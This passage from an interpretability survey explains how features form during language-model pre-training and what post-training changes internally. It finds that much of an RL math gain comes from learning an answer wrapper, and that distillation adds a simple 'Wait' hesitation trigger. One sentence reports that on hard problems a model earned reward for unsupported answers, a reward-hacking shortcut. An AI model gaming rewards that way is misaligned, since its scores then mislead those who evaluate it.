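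The loss falls steeply before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues attribute this early drop to the model learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They found that the model's predictions quickly approached the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and that the loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone.

The turning point appeared again in two Pythia-160M models trained with other random seeds, in a reproduction of GPT-2, and with a crosscoder trained on different text. Using only 16 checkpoints gave nearly the same curves. The timing is therefore fairly convincing for small models of this kind, but the public checkpoints of BLOOM and OLMo start too late to test it in those models.

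More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. The order was clearer among features that the researchers identified by fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

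A simpler method is to train an SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this with Pythia-12B on the text of questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganizing its features. But an SAE fitted to the final model can miss a feature that points in a different direction at an earlier checkpoint, and the directions in Pythia do rotate. The percentages also can't show whether the features helped answer any questions, because they only measure activity.

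### Features that take over from one another

To connect features with task scores, Ge and colleagues computed attribution scores at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M for induction, IOI and four kinds of subject–verb agreement. They give the most detail on one kind of agreement, found in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are".

| Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 18341 | Plural nouns |
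| 47045 | Plural nouns, mainly as subjects |
| 68813 | Compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun |
| 50159 | The end of such a phrase |
| 69636 | The end of such a phrase, more accurately |

The plural-noun features formed first. This order makes sense, since detecting that "teachers" is plural is enough to handle "The teachers are", while the phrase features help when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Features 68813, 50159 and 69636 then each became, in turn, the largest contributor to the margin. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the circuit evolving, with more accurate detectors of phrase endings replacing less accurate ones.

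Another possibility is that the model kept one feature and the crosscoder split it into several, each covering a different period of training. Ge and colleagues found this with three features that respond to long passages of repeated text and contribute to the induction task. Each existed during a separate period of training. They then searched crosscoders of different sizes for features with similar decoder vectors. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one, but larger crosscoders used more features to cover the whole period.

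They consider this splitting rare and found it mainly among features that are active very often. They also think it reflects real but subtle changes in what the features respond to. But the agreement results come from their largest dictionary, where splitting is most likely. The difference in accuracy between features 50159 and 69636 suggests a real refinement, though testing a smaller crosscoder would help check this. If the smaller crosscoder has a single phrase-ending feature whose contribution stays steady, the handover is due more to the dictionary than to the model.

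### Are tens of features necessary and sufficient?

Ge and colleagues ranked the features by their average score over all checkpoints. Ablating a few tens of the top features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. On the task of agreement with an intervening phrase, random sets of features of the same size had far less effect. The researchers conclude that their method finds the components that are necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

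This conclusion holds in a limited sense for agreement but not for IOI. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues report that ablating the top features badly damaged performance on IOI, but keeping only those features did not restore it. They suggest that the task requires more than the features that distinguish the two names. This could be because the corrupted prompts change only which name appears twice, so the scores leave out whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

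Even for agreement, the tests cover only one layer. Later layers receive all their information through the residual stream at layer 6, so a few features that restore the margin there must carry most of the information about the verb. But because the test leaves the rest of the model intact, it doesn't show how earlier layers computed those features or which later components convert them into a preference for "are". It also shows only that the set is necessary as a whole, which doesn't mean each feature in it is necessary. The task also needs few features because the answer depends on one property of one noun. A benchmark question that combines several facts might need far more.

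The ranking gives too little weight to features that form late, because the 32 checkpoints are not evenly spaced. Eleven come from the first 512 steps, when few features have formed, and only twelve come from the last 93% of training. A feature that adds 0.4 to the margin from step 1,000 onward has an average score of 0.26. One that adds 0.6 at only the last twelve checkpoints averages 0.23 and ranks lower, although it matters more for the finished model.

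Averaging is even worse when an effect changes sign. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found such a change on IOI in the same Pythia-160M model. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". At step 2,000, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on only 32% of prompts, well below chance, even though its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a prompt that had a third name there.

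| | Original margin | Margin after replacement | Contribution of the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | 0.20 | −0.95 |
| Step 143,000 | 3.79 | −0.33 | 4.12 |

The part of the stream that hurt the model early on was essential by the end. Its average contribution over these two checkpoints is about 1.6, which is not representative of either. The experiment replaced whole vectors, so individual features may behave more consistently. Even so, researchers should rank features separately at each checkpoint before averaging. They can then test whether the top features from one checkpoint still work at another.

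### The Relative Indirect Effect

In a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Bayazit and colleagues compared two or three checkpoints at a time instead of 32. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, and chose checkpoints where accuracy or middle-layer activations changed markedly. For Pythia-1B, one crosscoder covered the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The first two fall during or at the end of the rise in agreement accuracy from about 50% to above 90%, and the last is near the end of training. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features for the middle layer's output.

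At each checkpoint *c*, they used integrated gradients to estimate a feature's indirect effect, IE, which is how much removing the feature would shift the log probabilities from the right verb towards the wrong one. The Relative Indirect Effect, RelIE, is the checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

For example, effects of 1.05, 0.65 and 0.29 add up to 1.99, so their shares are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after rounding. Bayazit and colleagues report this triple for a feature that detects the ending "-ans", as in "vans". The table includes some of their other examples.

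| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and endings mattered most early on, and features for broader grammatical categories mattered more later. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens performed about equally well and shared many of their important features, but many other features that were important at one checkpoint mattered little at the other. OLMo-1B likewise developed more abstract features long after its accuracy had mostly levelled off. Some of this turnover could be the kind of splitting that Ge and colleagues describe, rather than the model replacing one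 mechanism with another.

The feature descriptions may also be unrelated to what the features do on the agreement task, because they are based on the text that activates each feature most strongly. For example, several of the most important features at 286 billion tokens are labelled as newline detectors, yet the task's prompts are sentence beginnings such as "The octopi". A feature can have an effect only where it is active, so these features must also respond to something in the prompts.

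In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features responded to a single language, while later ones more often responded to several. Between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, the languages came to share more of their ten most important agreement features, although accuracy barely changed. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages than French or Spanish did, and most of those it shared detected punctuation or parentheses.

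RelIE compares a feature's effect across checkpoints but doesn't show how large the effect is, so effects of 10.5, 6.5 and 2.9 would give the same triple as the example above. Taking absolute values also hides a change from harmful to helpful. Effects of −0.4 and 0.4 at two checkpoints give shares of 0.5 and 0.5, as two equal positive effects would. Because the researchers set average effects below 0.1 to zero, effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 would make a feature look specific to the middle checkpoint. Reporting the signed effects alongside the shares would avoid these problems.

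The crosscoder also fits later checkpoints less well. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The features therefore capture less of the finished model, and a fall in a feature's effect may be partly due to this poorer fit.

Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by ablating the ten most important features on each agreement task, one at a time, and ranking them by the ratio of the ablation's effects on two checkpoints. These rankings had an average correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Their average correlation with the equivalent ratio of decoder norms was lower, at 0.787 in Pythia and 0.843 in OLMo. On one Pythia task it was only 0.316, compared with 0.934 for RelIE. A feature's presence is thus an unreliable guide to its importance, at least early in training.

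These ablations are good evidence that the top features matter at particular checkpoints. The researchers caution that integrated gradients "does not strictly guarantee causal relationships", though they note that earlier work found a strong correlation with exact interventions. Exact ablation removes that concern for the features they tested, but the ablation is still done on models that have already been trained.

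### Features that last

Some features form early and remain for the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues looked for them in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M by training separate SAEs at seven checkpoints and matching features that were active on the same tokens. They found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 were present at step 1,000. Because separately trained SAEs learn partly different features, a feature may go unmatched even though the model still has it.

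In Pythia-160M, ablating these features together raised the loss by 0.90, more than ablating equally broad features that hadn't lasted, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. Oddly, ablating narrow features as a further control raised the loss in that model by 0.24, more than ablating the broad features that hadn't lasted. So persistence seems to be correlated with importance, and breadth alone doesn't explain the effect.

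Choosing only features with readable labels would have missed nearly all of the effect. Stecher and colleagues split the 51 features into 32 with reasonably clear labels, such as words that begin a sentence, and 19 that respond mostly to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Ablating the 32 together raised the loss by 0.001, while ablating the 19 raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide confidence interval.

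The researchers also found that the tokens a feature responds to settle much earlier than its decoder direction. Replacing the final decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features did. They infer that most of a persistent feature's importance comes from later adjustments to its direction. But directions throughout the model change during training, so an old direction may be meaningless in the final model for reasons unrelated to the feature. Substituting random directions of the same length would show how much of the increase is specific to the old directions.

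Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It also concerns the loss on ordinary text, so it doesn't link the persistent features to any benchmark.

### The output layer also has to learn

An early feature may have little effect simply because the final matrix, which converts the last residual stream vector into logits, can't use it yet. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied how this matrix, called the unembedding or readout, develops. If **h** is the last vector and **w** is the matrix row for a token, the token's logit is **h** · **w**, and between two checkpoints it changes by

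$$\Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}+\Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}$$

In one dimension, suppose *h* rises from 1 to 2 and *w* from 0.1 to 0.5. The logit, *hw*, rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Of that 0.9 increase, 0.1 comes from the change in *h* alone, 0.4 from the change in *w* alone, and 0.4 from the two changes together. The same applies to an attribution score, because the gradient of the margin passes through the readout, so a feature's score can rise while its activation and decoder vector stay the same.

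He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights instead of to activations, so that each token's row at every checkpoint became a sum of a few features. In the Pythia models, which train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became detectable in Pythia-160M's rows by step 1,000. This timing coincides with the turning point in Ge et al.'s crosscoders and falls within the rise in Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy, which runs from roughly step 60 to step 2,000.

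By step 512, a linear probe on the last vector of Pythia-6.9B could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The probe shows only that the information was present, but a researcher who looked only at the model's accuracy would conclude that it hadn't learned to recognize number.

The researchers also applied the readout of one checkpoint to the vectors of another. In Pythia-1B, applying the final readout to the step-1,000 vectors raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Accuracy fell to 57% when they rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depends on how the two sets of coordinates line up. The evidence from ordinary text is firmer. The step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on step-256 vectors by 1.50, and later readouts still did better after alignment.

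To test whether the readout sets the timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Quadrupling its learning rate halved the step at which its features typically peaked, and the model used available information sooner. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. This is an intervention on training, but it comes from one run per setting of a very small model, where the readout holds 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

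Studies of feature formation would benefit most from adding a probe for the feature at each checkpoint. If the probe's accuracy rises well before the task score, the feature formed before the score rose, and the cause of the rise may lie in later layers or in the readout.

### Did forming the feature cause the rise?

Timing alone can sometimes rule out a feature as the cause of an improvement. According to He and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that large models suddenly improve at induction about 1–2% of the way through training, which would be around steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. Most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues identified in Pythia-6.9B formed after step 10,000. If the model followed the usual timing, these features can't have started the improvement, though they may have refined it.

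However, a feature that forms before an ability does not necessarily cause it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in 30 small transformers with identical settings, the time when a previous-token head formed predicted when induction would appear. The rank correlation was 0.977, with a typical lead time of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but only 50 steps ahead. Runs that learn quickly may simply reach both stages sooner. In OLMo-2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens while induction was still absent, so the head was not sufficient for it.

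Moving a component between checkpoints provides stronger evidence. In Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin traced an attention head that helps the finished model by suppressing the repeated name. At step 2,000, when the model did worst, the head directed less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. By step 3,000, it directed 85% there. Copying the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model raised accuracy from 32% to 69% and closed 35% of the gap in the margin. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

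What this head learned by the end of training is therefore enough to produce a large part of the improvement. The head may have contributed less to the actual recovery, because the researchers copied the weights from the end of training. One thousand steps after the low point, the head's direct effect against the repeated name was only about a fifth of its final value. Copying the weights from that checkpoint would better test what caused the early recovery.

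The most direct test is to prevent a structure from forming and see whether the score still rises. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In ordinary training, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, and accuracy on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. The researchers then trained new models with an added penalty:

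$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive *λ* discourages this attention. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the jump on BLiMP did not occur. This is much better evidence of a cause than the order of the two events or the results of ablating heads in a finished model. Chen and colleagues point out that ablation shows at most what a model needs when it runs, not what it needed in order to learn.

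The penalty may be too broad to identify one mechanism, because it discourages any strong attention from a verb to its subject, and almost any way of getting subject-verb agreement right might require that attention. Suppressing the attention for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, which suggests that the attention pattern also competes with other useful strategies.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that some models still learned to copy repeated sequences when researchers penalized the attention pattern typical of induction heads. These models read the information from a neighbouring position instead. The usual pattern may well cause the improvement in ordinary training, but blocking it doesn't always prevent a model from learning to copy.

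A complementary test is to supply a structure early. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model in which researchers fixed one head's attention to the induction pattern from the start of training. The loss then fell smoothly, without the usual plateau and sudden drop. When they weakened the supplied pattern, the sudden drop gradually returned. This links the timing of the drop to how long the model takes to form the pattern.

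These experiments manipulate attention, not crosscoder features. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the phrase-ending feature by restarting training from a checkpoint before step 1,000 and penalizing activity along that feature's direction. Since the direction rotates during training, they would have to keep updating it, and they would need a probe to check that the model hadn't stored the same information elsewhere. They would also need a control run with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated direction. If agreement accuracy rose at the usual point in training in the control run but not in the run that penalized the feature, that would be good evidence that the improvement depended on the feature.

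## What changes inside a model when post-training raises its score

Developers usually train a language model further after pre-training, and this post-training can sharply raise its scores on mathematics benchmarks. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

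Explaining a gain in score requires comparing two models. A feature that adds 0.8 to the margin both before and after RL may be essential to the score, but it doesn't account for the improvement.

### Attribution without the gain

Two studies from 2025 applied gradient attribution to models before and after post-training, but neither traced how the models reach correct answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits of attention heads in several models. Its clean and corrupted inputs differed in how the response began. A reasoning model might open with "Okay, so I have this problem", while the base model started directly on the solution. The heads it found therefore help explain a difference in style, which may or may not affect whether the answer is right.

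Distillation and ordinary training on written solutions added many heads to the circuits, and most of them stayed. GRPO added a few, which came and went during training. Park and colleagues switched off some of the new heads in two distilled models and tested them on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The smaller model solved one fewer problem (accuracy fell from 30.0% to 26.6%) and the larger one solved four more (accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3%), so the test doesn't show that the new heads produced the gain from post-training.

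In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), Zhang, Hao and colleagues found that RL generally strengthened the connections between layers and spread importance more evenly among them. They used only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after RL, and measured each version's loss on its own output. This makes the two versions easier to compare, but leaves out every question that RL turned from wrong to right.

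### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connected individual features with the gain more directly. Its method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains a single SAE on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, then applies it unchanged to each. Every feature therefore keeps one decoder direction throughout, whereas a crosscoder gives it a separate direction at each checkpoint. The fixed direction makes activations easy to compare across checkpoints, but a feature whose direction rotates during training may appear to weaken.

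The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, with 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The SAE had 12,288 features for the residual stream at layer 27, near the end of the model. For each feature, Du and colleagues calculated the drift, the change in its mean activation between the base model and the final checkpoint *T*:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(T) - \bar f_i(0)$$

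The features were selected by drift, not by gradient attribution. Drift measures how much more active a feature has become, but not how much the score depends on it. Suppose one feature's activation rises by 0.5 and each unit of activation adds 0.02 to the margin, while another's rises by only 0.1 but each unit adds 0.5. The second feature adds five times as much to the margin (0.05 versus 0.01), even though its drift is only a fifth as large.

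Only about ten features changed substantially. RL amplified features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas, and suppressed features that responded more to the people, objects and units in the problem, or to connecting text. About 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 steps. Other RL algorithms changed the main features in the same direction, but the overall patterns of drift agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.42.

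The dictionary left 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so large changes could have gone undetected. Du and colleagues also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This drift may therefore reflect how the model prepares to start its answer more than how it works through the problem. They found the largest drift in the late layers, but the change may have begun in earlier ones.

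### Right answers and the required wrapper

The reward required a correct number inside an answer tag or a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore graded each response both strictly, requiring the correct answer and this wrapper, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of all responses, right or wrong, that had a valid wrapper. In one example, the base model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the wrapper, so it failed under strict grading. After RL, the model did much the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

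If a model tags right and wrong answers equally often, its strict accuracy equals its lenient accuracy times its tag rate. This gives 0.275 × 0.092 = 0.025 for the base model and 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164 after RL, close to the measured 0.175. Raising only the tag rate to its final value would give 0.147, and raising only lenient accuracy would give 0.028. By this estimate, the higher tag rate accounts for nearly all of the gain in strict accuracy.

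Du and colleagues steered the base model to test whether the amplified features could cause such a gain. They added these features' decoder directions, scaled by a strength α, to the model's residual stream.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base, steered with α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
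| Base, steered with α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Base, steered with α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At the best strength, steering raised strict accuracy slightly above the level after RL, while lenient accuracy changed little. Steering in random directions did not produce a similar peak. The proportions and confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 questions, on which the steered model would have given 23 strictly correct answers, the RL model 21 and the base model 6. The steered and RL models are indistinguishable on these counts, but both clearly beat the base model. This is good evidence that amplifying the features is sufficient to change the format. It doesn't show that RL worked only through those features, because another change to the model might also make it use the wrapper.

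### What the "around 80%" refers to

The abstract and introduction of the study state that steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but they don't specify which score this means. The share recovered is

$$\frac{\text{steered}-\text{base}}{\text{after RL}-\text{base}}$$

At α = 10, the gain in strict accuracy from steering is about 114% of the gain from RL (0.142/0.125). The ratio is 115% for the tag rate and about 176% for lenient accuracy, but the RL gain in lenient accuracy is only 0.033, or four questions. None of the published results gives 80%, so that figure should not be quoted as the share of reasoning ability that steering recovers. The results support the claim that steering matched a gain in strict accuracy that came mostly from the wrapper.

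A comparison with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, suggests that what post-training changes also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, examples raised the base model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, which is 97% of the gain from RL (0.760 without examples). On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, only 36% of the gain from RL (0.614).

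### Gains beyond the format

Longer training probably improved accuracy as well as format, though the evidence for the accuracy gain is weaker. Du and colleagues found that the learning rate had caused an apparent plateau, so they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model in that test, and the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983. With nearly every answer wrapped, strict accuracy was also 0.408. If this test also had 120 questions and the two results are treated as independent, the lenient gain is 13 questions, or about 1.8 standard errors.

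A model may already have been able to solve some of the time the problems it seems to learn in post-training. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right afterward. When they sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts and solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. RL therefore made success on these problems more reliable. But with only 29 problems, up to about 10% of such problems could still be beyond the base model at the 95% confidence level. Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct final number, especially over 64 attempts.

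The difficulty of the training problems affects which features change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also used the same SAE throughout RL. Training on easy problems strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation and suppressed those for deliberate reasoning. Medium-difficulty problems, which improved accuracy the most, strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. On hard problems, the model sometimes earned a reward for an answer with no supporting work, and training could reinforce this shortcut. These results describe how active the features were, not how they affected the scores.

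### Features that arithmetic depends on

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the reasoning itself. They chose a small set that was active on the base model's rare correct solutions, distinguished hard problems from trivial ones, grew stronger across several mathematics benchmarks, and was prominent late in solutions. Ablating this set after RL lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Ablating a set of format features changed accuracy by at most 0.008, and ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. In one example without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote a structured-looking solution but got the numbers wrong.

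Because of the controls, this is much stronger evidence than the features' labels would be. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained SAEs on high- and low-reward solutions and found features that separated the two. It mainly examines what this separation measures, since a feature might, for example, only detect whether a solution is complete.

The ablations show that the RL model relies on the arithmetic features, but not that they caused its improvement, since removing them might hurt the base model just as much. Adding them to the base model helped little. Even holding their activations at chosen levels raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The features stayed active as the RL model wrote its solution but faded in the base model, so their effect may depend on computation that a fixed addition can't supply.

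The size of the effect is also uncertain, since GSM8K scores dropped by 0.30 to 0.37 in other tests from the same study. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablations there were inconclusive. The causal evidence therefore comes only from one layer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Learning the difference between two models

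A fixed SAE describes activations, which are the result of everything the model has computed so far. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, describe changes in the computation itself. A transcoder adapter is a sparse network that learns the difference between the same MLP layer before and after post-training:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x})$$

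Here *T* is the adapter and **x** is the layer's input. If post-training had left a layer unchanged, its adapter could output zero. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the whole layer, so many of its features describe computation that both models share. The adapters model only the difference, so they need far fewer features, with averages of 0.1 to 10 active per token compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything.

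Hu and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's MLP layers with those of the base model and added an adapter to each. They then trained only the adapters, so that the combined model's activations and predictions matched the reasoning model's. They did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, paired with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and for Qwen2.5-32B, paired with the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Hu and colleagues studied only the 7B pair and reported that the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain. The current version adds the 32B pair and describes the recovery only as a large fraction. The 32B adapters nearly matched the reasoning model. The 7B adapters fell short, but fully retraining the MLP layers on the same data left a similar gap. The data may be the main cause, because the adapters were trained on QwQ-32B's solutions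 and the 7B reasoning model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

All these runs used the reasoning model's attention layers. Without adapters, this mixture of the two models averaged only 29.4% on four benchmarks, so the changes to attention were not enough on their own. They may still have been necessary, because Hu and colleagues didn't report combining the adapters with the base model's attention, so the recovered gain can't be credited to the MLP features alone.

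### Most changes are not about reasoning

In the 7B pair, a language model classified 48% of the adapter features as general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% related to behaviors distinctive of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking an answer. Hu and colleagues removed each class from the full adapter, which averaged 55.2% on the benchmarks and 7,216 tokens per response. They also added each class to a small set of template features, which respond to the formatting tokens around the user's question and keep the output coherent.

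| Class | Features | Accuracy when added (points) | Length when added (tokens) | Accuracy when removed (points) | Length when removed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behavior | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that technical and language features affect accuracy more than reasoning features do, relative to their effect on length. But the reasoning features had the largest absolute effect on both, even though there were far fewer of them. The differences in accuracy between the classes are small, so the ranking is uncertain.

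The template features had a much larger effect than any of these classes. Adding them alone raised average accuracy from 29.4% to 46.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full adapter's 55.2%. Part of this increase probably came from reducing repetitive text, which the mixed model fell into in 32% of its responses without adapters. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much the template features contributed to the gain from post-training.

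### Tracing the word "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then check or revise their work. Hu and colleagues traced one case on a 2025 AIME problem, where the model had correctly concluded that a sum was 70 and its most likely next token was "Wait". The nodes of their attribution graph were adapter features, input tokens and output logits, and they computed the edges with relevance propagation through the base model's layers. The graph therefore shows how the changes from post-training interact, but it doesn't break the base model's own computation into nodes.

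The largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words. These features received input from template features and from the tokens of the text, but from few other adapter features. The graph showed no notable contribution from the answer "70", and no adapter features that checked it. Post-training seems to have added a fairly simple trigger for hesitation. The base model's layers may still do some checking, which the graph wouldn't show because it doesn't break down their computation.

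To test this account, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and roughly halved response length. Adding both groups to the mixed model restored the original frequency of "wait" and about three-quarters of the length, while adding only one group restored much less. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

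Removing these features from the adapter left accuracy unchanged on three of the four benchmarks and lowered it from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Suppressing them in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. The graph therefore explains a behavior that accompanies the higher scores, but most of the gain must come from other changes.

### Format, elicitation and new ability

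Both studies found that post-training changed many features with no obvious role in solving problems, and that small groups of features controlled the form of the response. Du and colleagues added the wrapper with little change in lenient accuracy, and Hu and colleagues removed most of the hesitation with little loss of accuracy. This agreement is encouraging because the studies used such different methods. But Du and colleagues studied RL, while the detailed results of Hu and colleagues come from a distilled model, so neither study confirms the other's explanation of a particular gain.

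The share of a gain that comes from formatting depends on the model and the grader. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In a related test, the base model gave no final answer in 12.2% of its responses. If those responses had been correct as often as the rest, the base model's accuracy would have been only about 11.4%, so missing answers explain little of this gain.

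Elicitation means that training brings out an ability the base model already has. The steering results support this explanation for the format, and the 29 problems support it for part of the gain on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in the generated text. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the RL model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35%, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. A few well-placed tokens can therefore redirect a solution, but copying a reasoning model's visible habits is not enough. These results also don't show that the base model could have made the choices itself, because the RL model supplied them.

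The adapters are less informative about elicitation, because their features show where the MLP computation changed but not whether the change is a new computation or a small adjustment to an existing one. The hesitation circuit is the clearest case of reuse, because its features read mostly from representations already in the base model.

Neither study establishes that post-training created a new ability. The higher lenient accuracy after longer training could come from a new method or from more reliable use of an old one. Repeated sampling can't fully distinguish these explanations. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the RL model solved 61.4%, but they point out that a finite number of attempts doesn't reveal everything a model can produce. Du and colleagues describe a more direct test, a synthetic benchmark whose features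 are known in advance, but report no results from it.

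## Tracing on full benchmarks

Subject–verb agreement and IOI prompts follow templates, so a model can probably handle every prompt in much the same way. The questions in a science test share little besides their format, so a list of the most important features for such a test might mix features from several unrelated mechanisms, or consist mainly of features the model needs for almost any text.

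### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani test whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur from question to question, and specific, meaning that removing a circuit hurts performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. They study five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, the color questions from MIB, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

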